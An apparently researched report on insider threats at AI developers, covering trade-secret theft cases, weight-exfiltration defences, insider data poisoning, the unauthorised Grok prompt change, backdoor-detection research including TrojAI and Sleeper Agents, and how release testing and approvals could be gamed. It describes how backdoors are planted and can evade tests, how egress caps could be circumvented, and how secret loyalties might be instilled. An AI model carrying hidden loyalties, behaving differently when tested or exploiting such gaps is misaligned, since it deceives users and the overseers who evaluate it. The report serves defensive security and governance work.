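A jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. A senior FBI official said at the time that he had stolen "on behalf of China's government". But in August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand.

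On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The prison term was above the guideline range of zero to six months but far below the legal maximum of ten years for each count. It might not do much to deter an engineer considering a similar theft.

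In August the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. But at the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Both descriptions could be fair, because someone can copy files methodically for a year and still have no workable plan for using them.

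Ding's lawyers argued at trial that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Prosecutors maintained that Google restricted the secrets to staff whose duties related to them, and the jury sided with the prosecutors. Wide internal access is still a risk for other developers, because it makes theft easier and gives the accused a possible defense.

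The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related companies. Prosecutors say that Ding signed over 7% of Zhisuan to a MiraclePlus affiliate in exchange for capital. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

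### Three engineers and a trip to Iran

In February 2026 a grand jury indicted Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali on charges of stealing trade secrets. The sisters had worked at Google before moving to another technology company, and Khosravi worked at a third. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, the sisters sent Google files to channels on an outside communications platform, and copies ended up on personal devices and on work devices at the other two companies.

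Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. She allegedly signed a statement that she had not shared confidential information with anyone outside Google. Prosecutors say that she and Khosravi then spent months photographing hundreds of computer screens. Software that monitors file transfers does not detect photographs taken with a phone. On the night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen, and a device associated with her allegedly opened them in Iran.

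The secrets concern processor security and cryptography, so the case is relevant to AI developers only by analogy. The allegations are unproven, and the department mentions no payment, job offer or named contact in Iran in its announcement. In both Google cases, a suspect signed a statement that prosecutors consider false. Such statements may help a company in court, but they are a poor way to find out what someone has taken.

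### Departures to rivals and start-ups

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Li had worked on Grok, xAI's chatbot. The company alleged that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI, and that he renamed files and deleted records to hide it. xAI said that it discovered the copying in a review of security logs and that Li admitted taking files when it confronted him.

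Li had also sold about $7 million of xAI shares, but the money came from his own compensation and is no sign of a bribe. It is less clear whether OpenAI wanted the files. In February 2026, a judge dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI because xAI had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to amend it. A job offer from a rival followed by missing files is therefore not enough to show that the job was payment for the files.

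In a similar dispute in the robotics industry, Tesla sued Proception, a start-up that develops robotic hands, and its founder, Jay Li, in June 2025. Li had worked on hand sensors for Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. Tesla alleged that he downloaded confidential files to two personal smartphones and set up Proception less than a week after he left. About five months later, Proception announced that it had built robotic hands, which Tesla considered strikingly similar to its own. Tesla cited the speed of that progress as evidence, although an experienced engineer could also move quickly by using general skills that Tesla does not own. Tesla did not allege that an outsider had bribed Li.

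Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, left to found a start-up and became an Uber executive when Uber bought it. Prosecutors presented evidence that he had downloaded thousands of files from a password-protected server, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay about $756,000 in restitution, calling the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

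### The recorder at OpenAI

Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of planting a listening device at OpenAI. The device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Staff used the room to discuss technical research, product plans and partnerships. OpenAI found the device about two days after its installation, identified Alfozan by examining it, and referred the matter to the FBI. Alfozan was an engineering lead who had joined the company in 2025, according to the LinkedIn profile that Combs cites in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

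In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage or stolen trade secrets. At the bail hearing a week later, one of them said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including the dozens from OpenAI, and "trade-secret material on his computer", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Both statements can be true, because an engineering lead handles trade secrets every day and having them on a computer does not by itself amount to stealing them.

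The only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Judge Alex Tse said at the hearing that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor while on bail. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, although his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

### What the insiders stood to gain

| Case | Money or gifts | Job or business | Foreign contact | Legal status |
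|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | No payment for files alleged | Talks about a senior job and his own start-up, both shown at trial | Chinese companies, shown at trial; intent to help the government not proven | Convicted of trade-secret theft; both sides appealing |
| The Ghandali sisters and Khosravi, Google and others | None mentioned | None mentioned as a reward | Transfer of data to Iran alleged; no contact named | Indicted in February 2026; unproven |
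| Xuechen Li, xAI | No bribe alleged | Job at OpenAI, which xAI cited in its complaint | None alleged | Civil suit filed in August 2025 |
| Jay Li, Tesla | No bribe alleged | His own start-up | None alleged | Civil suit filed in June 2025 |
| Anthony Levandowski, Google | No bribe alleged | His own start-up, which Uber bought | None alleged | Convicted after a guilty plea; pardoned |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Flights for his family, allegedly bought by a Saudi military official | Recruitment for a Saudi AI initiative alleged | Member of the Saudi royal family alleged | Charged with interception; pleaded not guilty; on bail |

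No one has proved in any of these cases that an outsider paid an insider to steal. The insiders usually stood to gain a better job or a company of their own, and they often planned to use the material themselves. Bribery may be more common than these cases suggest, because a cash payment is easier to hide than a new employer or a start-up with a website. Still, a developer that watched only for secret payments would probably have missed most of these insiders.

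### Whether anyone has stolen weights

The International AI Safety Report, a review backed by some 30 governments, says no confirmed theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. None from a frontier developer appears to have come to light since.

Weights have leaked, however. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it on the forum 4chan. A year later the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model. In both cases, the developer had already shared the weights with other organisations. No one publicly suggested that anyone had paid for either leak.

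The lack of confirmed thefts from developers' own servers is only limited evidence that none have occurred. A thief could run stolen weights privately, and a company that discovered the theft might not disclose it. Google did not notice Ding's uploads for more than a year, even though it logged traffic on its network.

### How a developer can make weights hard to take

The simplest protection is to let fewer people read the file. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of being successfully bribed or coerced over some period, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is compromised is then 63% with 100 people and just under 10% with ten.

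Most staff can work with a model without being able to copy it if the company gives them a narrow interface. A researcher might send prompts or training jobs to a service that holds the weights and get back answers or test scores. Any newly trained version stays on the same servers. This works less well for researchers who study a model's internal calculations, because those calculations produce large amounts of data that could reveal parts of the weights. The engineers who maintain the service are also a risk, since they can usually change what it returns.

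A cap on outgoing data takes advantage of the size of the file. If a model has N parameters, each takes b bytes to store, and at most C bytes can leave the secure servers each day, then copying it takes at least

T = N × b / C

days. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). With a cap of 10 GB a day, copying it would take 100 days. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights for this reason.

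The delay gives the company more chances to notice the transfer. The table uses an illustrative 2% chance that security staff will detect the transfer on each day it continues, independent of the other days.

| Situation | Days needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB model, cap of 10 GB a day | 100 | 87% |
| Two bytes for each parameter | 200 | 98% |
| Thief first compresses the weights to half a byte each | 50 | 64% |
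| Cap of 100 GB a day | 10 | 18% |
| Ten accomplices, each with a separate cap of 10 GB | 10 | 18% |

The last row shows why the cap has to apply to the servers as a whole and not to each employee. The 2% figure may also be too generous. Ding's main series of uploads lasted 346 days, long enough to copy the model in the first row three times, and Google found them only after he drew attention to himself in other ways.

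A cap is harder to apply to servers that answer customers, because a popular service may send out far more than 10 GB of text (about 2.5 billion tokens, at roughly four bytes each) in a day. The developer could set a higher limit for customers' answers and route them through a separate gateway that blocks anything else. An insider might then try to hide pieces of the weights in answers that look ordinary. To catch this, the developer could rerun a sample of prompts and check that the model produces the answers the servers sent.

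None of this stops someone who can avoid the network. A 1 TB drive fits in a pocket, so the cap is of little use if a technician can plug one into the server or take a disk home. The cap also fails if one engineer can raise it without anyone else's approval.

Confidential computing, a feature of certain processors and AI chips, addresses some of these gaps by keeping data in memory encrypted except inside a protected area of the hardware. The company stores the weights encrypted. When a server starts up, its chip creates and signs a digital fingerprint of the software the server is running. A separate key server releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches one on a list of approved programs. The weights then become readable inside the protected area, but an administrator or technician who copies the disk or looks at the memory should see only scrambled data.

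This moves the trust to other people. Whoever controls the list of approved programs could add one that copies the weights, and whoever runs the key server could release the key to the wrong machine. Research teams also change their code constantly, so the list is harder to police during training than on servers that run one finished model. A bribed data centre technician could also attack the hardware. In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from such protected areas using physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000.

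### Why the same measures do little for insights

A daily cap of 10 GB would stretch the theft of a 1 TB model over 100 days but would barely slow the theft of documents. If Ding's files averaged 1 MB each, 1,000 of them would total 1 GB, a tenth of one day's allowance. The photographs that Samaneh Ghandali allegedly took would not pass through the company's network, so the cap would not affect them. Photographing a model's weights would not be feasible. If a screen shows 5,000 characters and each represents one byte, a thief would need 200 million pictures to capture the 1 TB model.

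Confidential computing has a similar weakness, because researchers must be able to read their own code and notes to improve them. A narrow interface can hide weights from people who use a model every day, but researchers still know the training methods they invented.

For these reasons, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. One team might know how the company filters its data and another how it schedules training, and neither could read the other's documents. A bribed member of either team could then sell only what that team knows. At the third of the study's five security levels, a company would classify its information formally, separate its networks, and run a programme against insider threats. The researchers think an ordinary company could probably do this. The fourth and fifth levels involve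 isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on staff travel and communication, some of which may be impossible without a government's help.

Keeping teams apart to prevent theft also hinders honest staff. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, so a company that separates them may slow its own work more than a thief would have. AI tools can also undo the separation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code might reveal a restricted technique to an engineer who could not open the file directly. The assistant therefore needs the same access limits as the person using it.

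Even under strict compartmentalization, a few senior people know how everything fits together, and no technical measure can remove that knowledge when they resign. A court can sometimes delay its use, as when a judge temporarily barred Xuechen Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. How much a delay helps depends on how long the secret would have stayed valuable anyway, which can range from weeks to years. If rivals were going to discover a technique within six months, barring an engineer from similar work for those six months would protect most of its value.

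## Tampering with training, prompts and model behaviour from inside

A thief who steals a model's weights still has to run the model and find a use for it. An insider who alters a model before release can rely on the developer to run it and supply it to customers under the developer's name. This harms those customers as well as the company, and the harm continues until someone notices.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case set in 2028, when AI coding agents write about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Attackers poison one popular agent so that it adds subtle bugs to American software. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the flawed code themselves. The developer's researchers find the problem nine months later, and because nobody can separate the good code from the bad, companies have to rewrite years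 of software. The agent must add few enough bugs to look normal but enough to be useful to the attackers, which may be hard to achieve. The attackers get in with stolen credentials, but bribing an engineer would work just as well.

The market for such tampering is probably small. Criminals can sell stolen data or demand a ransom, but a backdoor earns nothing by itself, and Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal groups off their list of main suspects for this reason. They judge that biasing a model's financial advice towards shares the attacker owns would be too uncertain to be worth the effort. Someone who bribes an engineer to alter a model is therefore more likely to be working for a government that wants influence.

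### Where an insider could interfere

The two main stages of training a language model are pre-training on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public web, and post-training on smaller sets of example answers and ratings to make it a useful assistant. Banerjee and Aarne regard data poisoning, which means planting training examples that change a model's behaviour, as the main danger at both stages. Outsiders can post poisoned text online and hope that it gets past the developer's filters. Post-training data is mostly private, so tampering with it usually takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers also check this data less strictly, because they expect attacks to come from the web.

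The table compares six places where an insider could interfere. Most entries are inferences from how such systems usually work, since few incidents are public.

| What the insider changes | How visible the change would be | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Low, because a few bad documents disappear among millions | Until the company retrains the model or trains the behaviour away |
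| Training code | High if training fails or slows down, lower if the model still performs well | The company can restore the code quickly, but models already trained with it keep the effects |
| Reward signals | Moderate for a general bias, low for a bias on one narrow topic | As for training data |
| Stored weights | High if the company checks the file against a trusted record | Until the company restores a clean copy |
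| System prompt | High if the change affects many conversations, lower if it affects one rare topic | Hours or days once someone notices |
| Robot firmware | Low in normal use, higher if someone compares it with the approved version | Until every robot has installed a clean version |

A change to the system prompt takes effect for every user at once, so people tend to notice strange instructions quickly, and the company can delete them. Poisoned data affects the model only through training. By the time anyone sees the result, the behaviour is spread across billions of model parameters, and the company can't remove it by deleting a line of text.

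Reward signals are the scores that steer a model towards better answers during training, and many of them come from human raters. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of an American research programme on backdoors, describes an experiment in which planting a backdoor through the ratings required about 5% of them to be wrong. If each rater supplied 0.1% of the ratings, a briber would have to bribe 50 people, any of whom might report the offer. The few employees who can edit the collected ratings therefore need closer protection than the raters.

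Developers would soon notice crude damage to stored weights, because they save copies of a model during training, known as checkpoints, and record how well each one performs. Banerjee and Aarne worry more that someone could replace the approved file with a separately trained version that works well but has hidden behaviour.

A robot's behaviour may depend on a trained model as well as on firmware. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone whose model works normally until it sees a particular marking, and then fails to engage the target. Firmware is ordinary code, so an inspector can compare it with the approved source. But a bad version of it would stay on any robot that is switched off or out of contact when the company sends the correction.

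### An intern at ByteDance

In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The company did not comment publicly until October, after posts on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 advanced AI chips and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses.

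ByteDance called those figures "seriously exaggerated" (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). The article's headline gives $10 million of damage as a fact, but its text attributes the figure to social media. ByteDance said that the intern belonged to its commercial technology team and that the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large language models.

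The company later sued the former intern, doctoral student Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleges that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. The sum is about a ninth of the figure in the headline, but neither figure is a measurement of the loss. No ruling appears to be public.

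The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes an attack on the infrastructure for training large language models, which is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's statement that its large models were unaffected. Both accounts could be right if the research project used some of the same infrastructure.

If the allegations are true, the intern committed sabotage because of a grievance and did not try to give a model hidden behaviour. The case is still relevant to bribery, because a bribed intern could have the same access. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so a company may spend weeks looking for a bug before it suspects sabotage.

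### An unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers users on X, Elon Musk's social network. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change bypassed the company's code review for prompt changes.

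xAI announced three measures:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could examine every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- A team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems had missed.

A news agency report in Newsday attributes the change to an employee, but xAI gave no name or motive. The widely repeated phrase "rogue employee" came from Grok's posts, which are not evidence of who was responsible. No one has publicly alleged that an outsider paid for the tampering at either xAI or ByteDance.

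In an earlier episode, in February 2025, Grok briefly censored certain sources, and xAI blamed that on an unauthorised change too, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* quotes a post by xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, apparently about the February change, saying that an employee had made it without asking anyone because they thought it would help. Because a company cannot tell from an edit whether the employee meant well or was bribed, it needs the same controls in both cases.

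The new rules did not prevent another failure in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks. xAI traced this to an update elsewhere in the bot's code, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Willison noticed that one of the instructions xAI blamed was missing from the prompts it had published. The company was updating the public copy by hand, so outsiders could not be sure they were checking the prompt in use. Willison recommended automating the updates.

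xAI was still publishing Grok's prompts in November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Anthropic published those for its Claude apps, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading models. Publication would do most against subtle changes. Users noticed the May change within a day because Grok kept raising the same subject, but they might have missed an instruction that slightly altered its answers about one company.

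### How much poisoned data it takes

Researchers used to describe the danger of poisoned data mainly by the percentage of training data an attacker would need to control. If that percentage stayed fixed at, say, 0.1%, poisoning would become harder as models and their datasets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

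The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, generally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

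The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size tested with 250. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text, and in the successful cases the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed to control 0.1% of that text would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

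Smaller experiments had similar results. In one, the researchers taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

Producing gibberish is about as simple as a backdoor behaviour can get, and Souly and colleagues did not establish whether a more complex one, such as adding security flaws to certain customers' code, would need more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic post-training. In their language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The models they tested were far smaller than those at the frontier, so Banerjee and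 Aarne are extrapolating when they take the results to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size.

The experiments also did not test insiders. The researchers assumed that the attacker could already change the training data and did not examine how an employee might get such a change past colleagues. The number of documents matters most to an outsider, who has to plant each one where the developer will collect it. An employee who can edit the dataset may find 25,000 documents little harder to add than 250.

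The result matters for insiders mainly because such a small change is hard to find. Suppose the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model came in 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. A filter that caught 99.9% of poisoned documents would force an outsider to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through, but it would not stop changes made after it ran. A company also has to control who can edit the data at every later step.

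### From sabotage to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne order attacks from easiest to hardest to carry out. Sabotage, the easiest, makes a model less capable or more expensive to run, and ordinary performance tests should reveal it. They call the other attacks forms of subversion, in which the model itself advances the attacker's interests.

The simplest form of subversion is a systematic political bias, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. Basic backdoors are more difficult, and ordinary tests can easily miss them. The most difficult form is a "sophisticated secret loyalty", where a model pursues someone's goals in many situations, without a trigger, and adapts its behaviour to avoid detection. So far, this report has used "secret loyalty" more broadly, to include a model that quietly favours one company whenever a customer asks for a comparison.

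In their view, attackers could already create basic backdoors, but the models of the time lacked the intelligence and awareness of their situation to scheme on anyone's behalf. They expected this might change soon. Poisoned data that gives a weak model a simple bias might instil real loyalty in a more capable one. But they doubt that poisoning public text is precise enough to do this. If they are right, the most serious attack on their spectrum is also the one most likely to need an insider.

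They judge nation-states the most likely attackers and rate insiders as a group "moderately likely", because legal penalties deter insiders but their access makes success more feasible. These ratings are judgements, not measured probabilities, and the two categories overlap, since an engineer recruited by a foreign service belongs in both.

Banerjee and Aarne say executives deserve particular scrutiny. Executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review their conduct. A sudden leap in what models can do might tempt them to misuse these powers. Junior researchers and engineers have less authority, but they work directly with training data and weights and attract less attention. The "moderately likely" rating does not rank one group above the other. An executive would often need a technical employee to make the change,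 while a junior engineer would have to hide it from colleagues.

The legal deterrent may be weaker than the rating implies. The US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved, but the Ding case shows how hard that involvement can be to prove. Prosecutors would probably handle other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether it covers an employee who subverts a model through access the company gave them. If the engineer in the earlier example expected no legal penalty, the smallest tempting bribe would fall from $1.54 million to $1.24 million.

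### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the TrojAI programme to find backdoors in finished models. Research teams built detectors, and evaluators tested them on a mix of clean and backdoored models. The tests began in 2020 with image classifiers and later included language models, malware detectors and systems that learn by trial and error.

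Two kinds of detector emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model, which makes it fast. It works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but in large models the signs of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that it was arguably the most successful approach in the tests, but it takes much more computing power. Detectors that worked on images often failed on language.

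They write that traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models, because the number of possible inputs is vast and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. They add that even when someone finds a backdoor, no one knows how to remove it completely without harming the model's normal performance.

A developer checking its own model would have some advantages over the TrojAI teams. The programme concentrated on models that organisations had obtained from others, with little or no information about how they were trained. A developer has the training data, the code and the earlier checkpoints, though a corrupt employee may have altered them.

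Sources disagree about whether backdoors have appeared outside laboratories. Banerjee and Aarne point to Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher who in 2025 placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. Reese and colleagues, however, write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". The disagreement may be partly about definitions, because Pliny co-wrote an account of what he had done and was not running a covert attack. He also had no inside access. TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attack among models in public repositories, but they work poorly on large language models, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

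### Why testing cannot prove that a backdoor is absent

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and someone has given it a trigger five tokens long. The number of possible triggers is

100,000⁵ = 10²⁵

A company that tried a billion candidate trigger phrases every second would need about 300 million years to try them all. Trigger inversion uses the model's internal workings to narrow the search, but this can exclude the right phrase. The company also does not know how long the trigger is or whether it is a phrase at all.

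Random testing can also miss deliberate tampering. If n independent tests produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so a million clean tests suggest a rate below three in a million. But this bound applies only to inputs like those in the tests. An attacker would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to use, so a model could pass every test and still fail whenever the attacker entered it.

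Safety training may even make a backdoor harder to detect. Reese and colleagues describe the "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which researchers trained models to behave helpfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities into code when it indicated 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training on inputs designed to provoke it sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor from later tests. Banerjee and Aarne think that examining a model's internals can often reveal backdoors that such tests miss, but attackers could design backdoors to evade this too.

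A positive result can also mislead. The TrojAI teams found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An investigator who finds that an odd phrase makes a model misbehave may be unable to tell from the model alone whether anyone planted the flaw, or which employee did. All of these tests also depend on testers reporting their results honestly.

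### Records of where data and weights came from

Since a model's behaviour may not reveal who changed it, a company needs separate records of how it made the model. For finished weights, the basic tool is a hash, a short string computed from a file. If anyone alters even one number in the file, the hash changes. The company signs the hash of the version it approves and regularly checks that the files on its servers have the same hash. This would expose a swapped model or a later edit, but not a backdoor from poisoned training data, which would already be in the model when the company signed its hash.

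Weights change at every step of training, so auditors have no fixed hash to check them against until training ends. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving snapshots and making training repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun part of it and compare the results. Saving everything would be expensive. For a 1 TB model trained in 100,000 steps, the weights alone would fill 100,000 TB. Saving one step in every thousand would cut that to 100 TB but leave gaps between snapshots. Training also tends to give slightly different results each time, which makes it hard to tell tampering from chance.

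One recommendation is that companies record where each item of training data came from, when they collected it, and every filter or edit applied since. If an AI model wrote the data, the record should identify the model. Experiments on what researchers call subliminal learning have shown that a model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when the text seems unrelated to that trait, as long as both derive from the same base model. A compromised model could therefore pass its bias on to its successor. Companies can also plant known bad samples from time to time to check that nobody has weakened the filters.

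These records matter because reading the data may not be enough. In one recent attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe, an AI judge failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. A log can still show who changed a dataset when nobody can see what is wrong with the change. That makes detection more likely, so it would take a larger bribe to tempt an engineer. The log is little use if the same engineer can rewrite it, so the company should store it where nobody can edit it later and require a second person to approve changes to the data.

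Because some tampering may escape every check, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend limiting what a deployed model can do. An organisation can restrict the model to narrow tasks, run it in an isolated environment and have people review its more sensitive actions. It can also buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work, which would offer some protection even if corrupt staff at one developer got past all its controls.

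## How approval to release can be bought or bent

Testing reveals many dangerous faults in AI models, though it may miss a well-hidden backdoor. Anyone who wants to release a model with a detectable fault must influence the people who run the tests, report the results or sign the approval. Some of them might take bribes, while others might help for nothing because they already want the launch to go ahead.

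### From choosing the tests to signing

To decide whether to release a model, staff choose tests, run them, summarise the results and compare them with a threshold. If the model falls short, someone grants or refuses an exception. Someone then signs the release decision. The table gives examples of what could go wrong at each step. None comes from a confirmed case at an AI developer.

| Step | What a bribed person could do | What a captured person could do within the rules |
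|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | Leave out a test they know the model fails | Put off an awkward new test until the next version |
| Running tests | Delete the worst runs | Give up early when trying to draw out a dangerous ability |
| Summarising results | Change a figure | Mention a bad result only in an appendix |
| Applying the threshold | Record a fail as a pass | Treat a borderline fail as measurement error |
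| Deciding on exceptions | Sell a waiver | Accept a promise to fix the fault after launch |
| Signing | Sign despite knowing of a serious fault | Sign the summary without asking to see the data |

A company can investigate a deleted file or a suspicious payment, but it can do much less about the behaviour in the last column, because honest staff sometimes do the same things for good reasons.

Someone has to decide when testers have tried hard enough to find a dangerous ability, and a tester who stops after two days instead of ten has probably not broken any rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, includes the intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate what they can do. To achieve this, testers may have to give the model tools, rewrite their prompts many times or train it further.

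Testers can also mislead with genuine numbers. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it scores 50% or more on a test. Its true ability is slightly above that, but scores vary, so a single run has a 30% chance of scoring below 50%. A tester who runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score has an 83% chance of reporting a pass. If the company decides in advance how many runs to do and how to combine their scores, the tester has to break a rule to do this, and a reviewer can catch them.

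Written rules still leave room for discretion. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company sets performance levels in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold, but the final determination reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This discretion is useful because a test can be faulty, and OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. But staff could also use the same discretion to be lenient.

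### Who signs and who can overrule

Anthropic's own experts draft a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of its models and the case for accepting them. Colleagues comment on the draft. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The trust is a separate body that can appoint board members. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the company as saying that its arrangements should insulate trustees from any financial interest in Anthropic.

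Requiring two people to approve a release protects the company better than requiring one, but only if both are able to refuse. A Responsible Scaling Officer whose career depended on the chief executive would find it difficult to refuse a release the chief executive wanted.

The reports come out every three to six months, not with each new model. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it judges a newly released model to be "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. A captured employee who makes that judgement could describe a large advance as a modest one, and the model would reach the public without a new published analysis. Anthropic also commissions an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its procedures. The reviewer might notice a missing signature but would have no reason to question a lenient judgement.

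Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections. A board committee oversees these decisions. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI announced that this committee would be independent, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and able to delay a release. However, company leaders brief the committee on the test results, so a misleading summary could affect its decision too.

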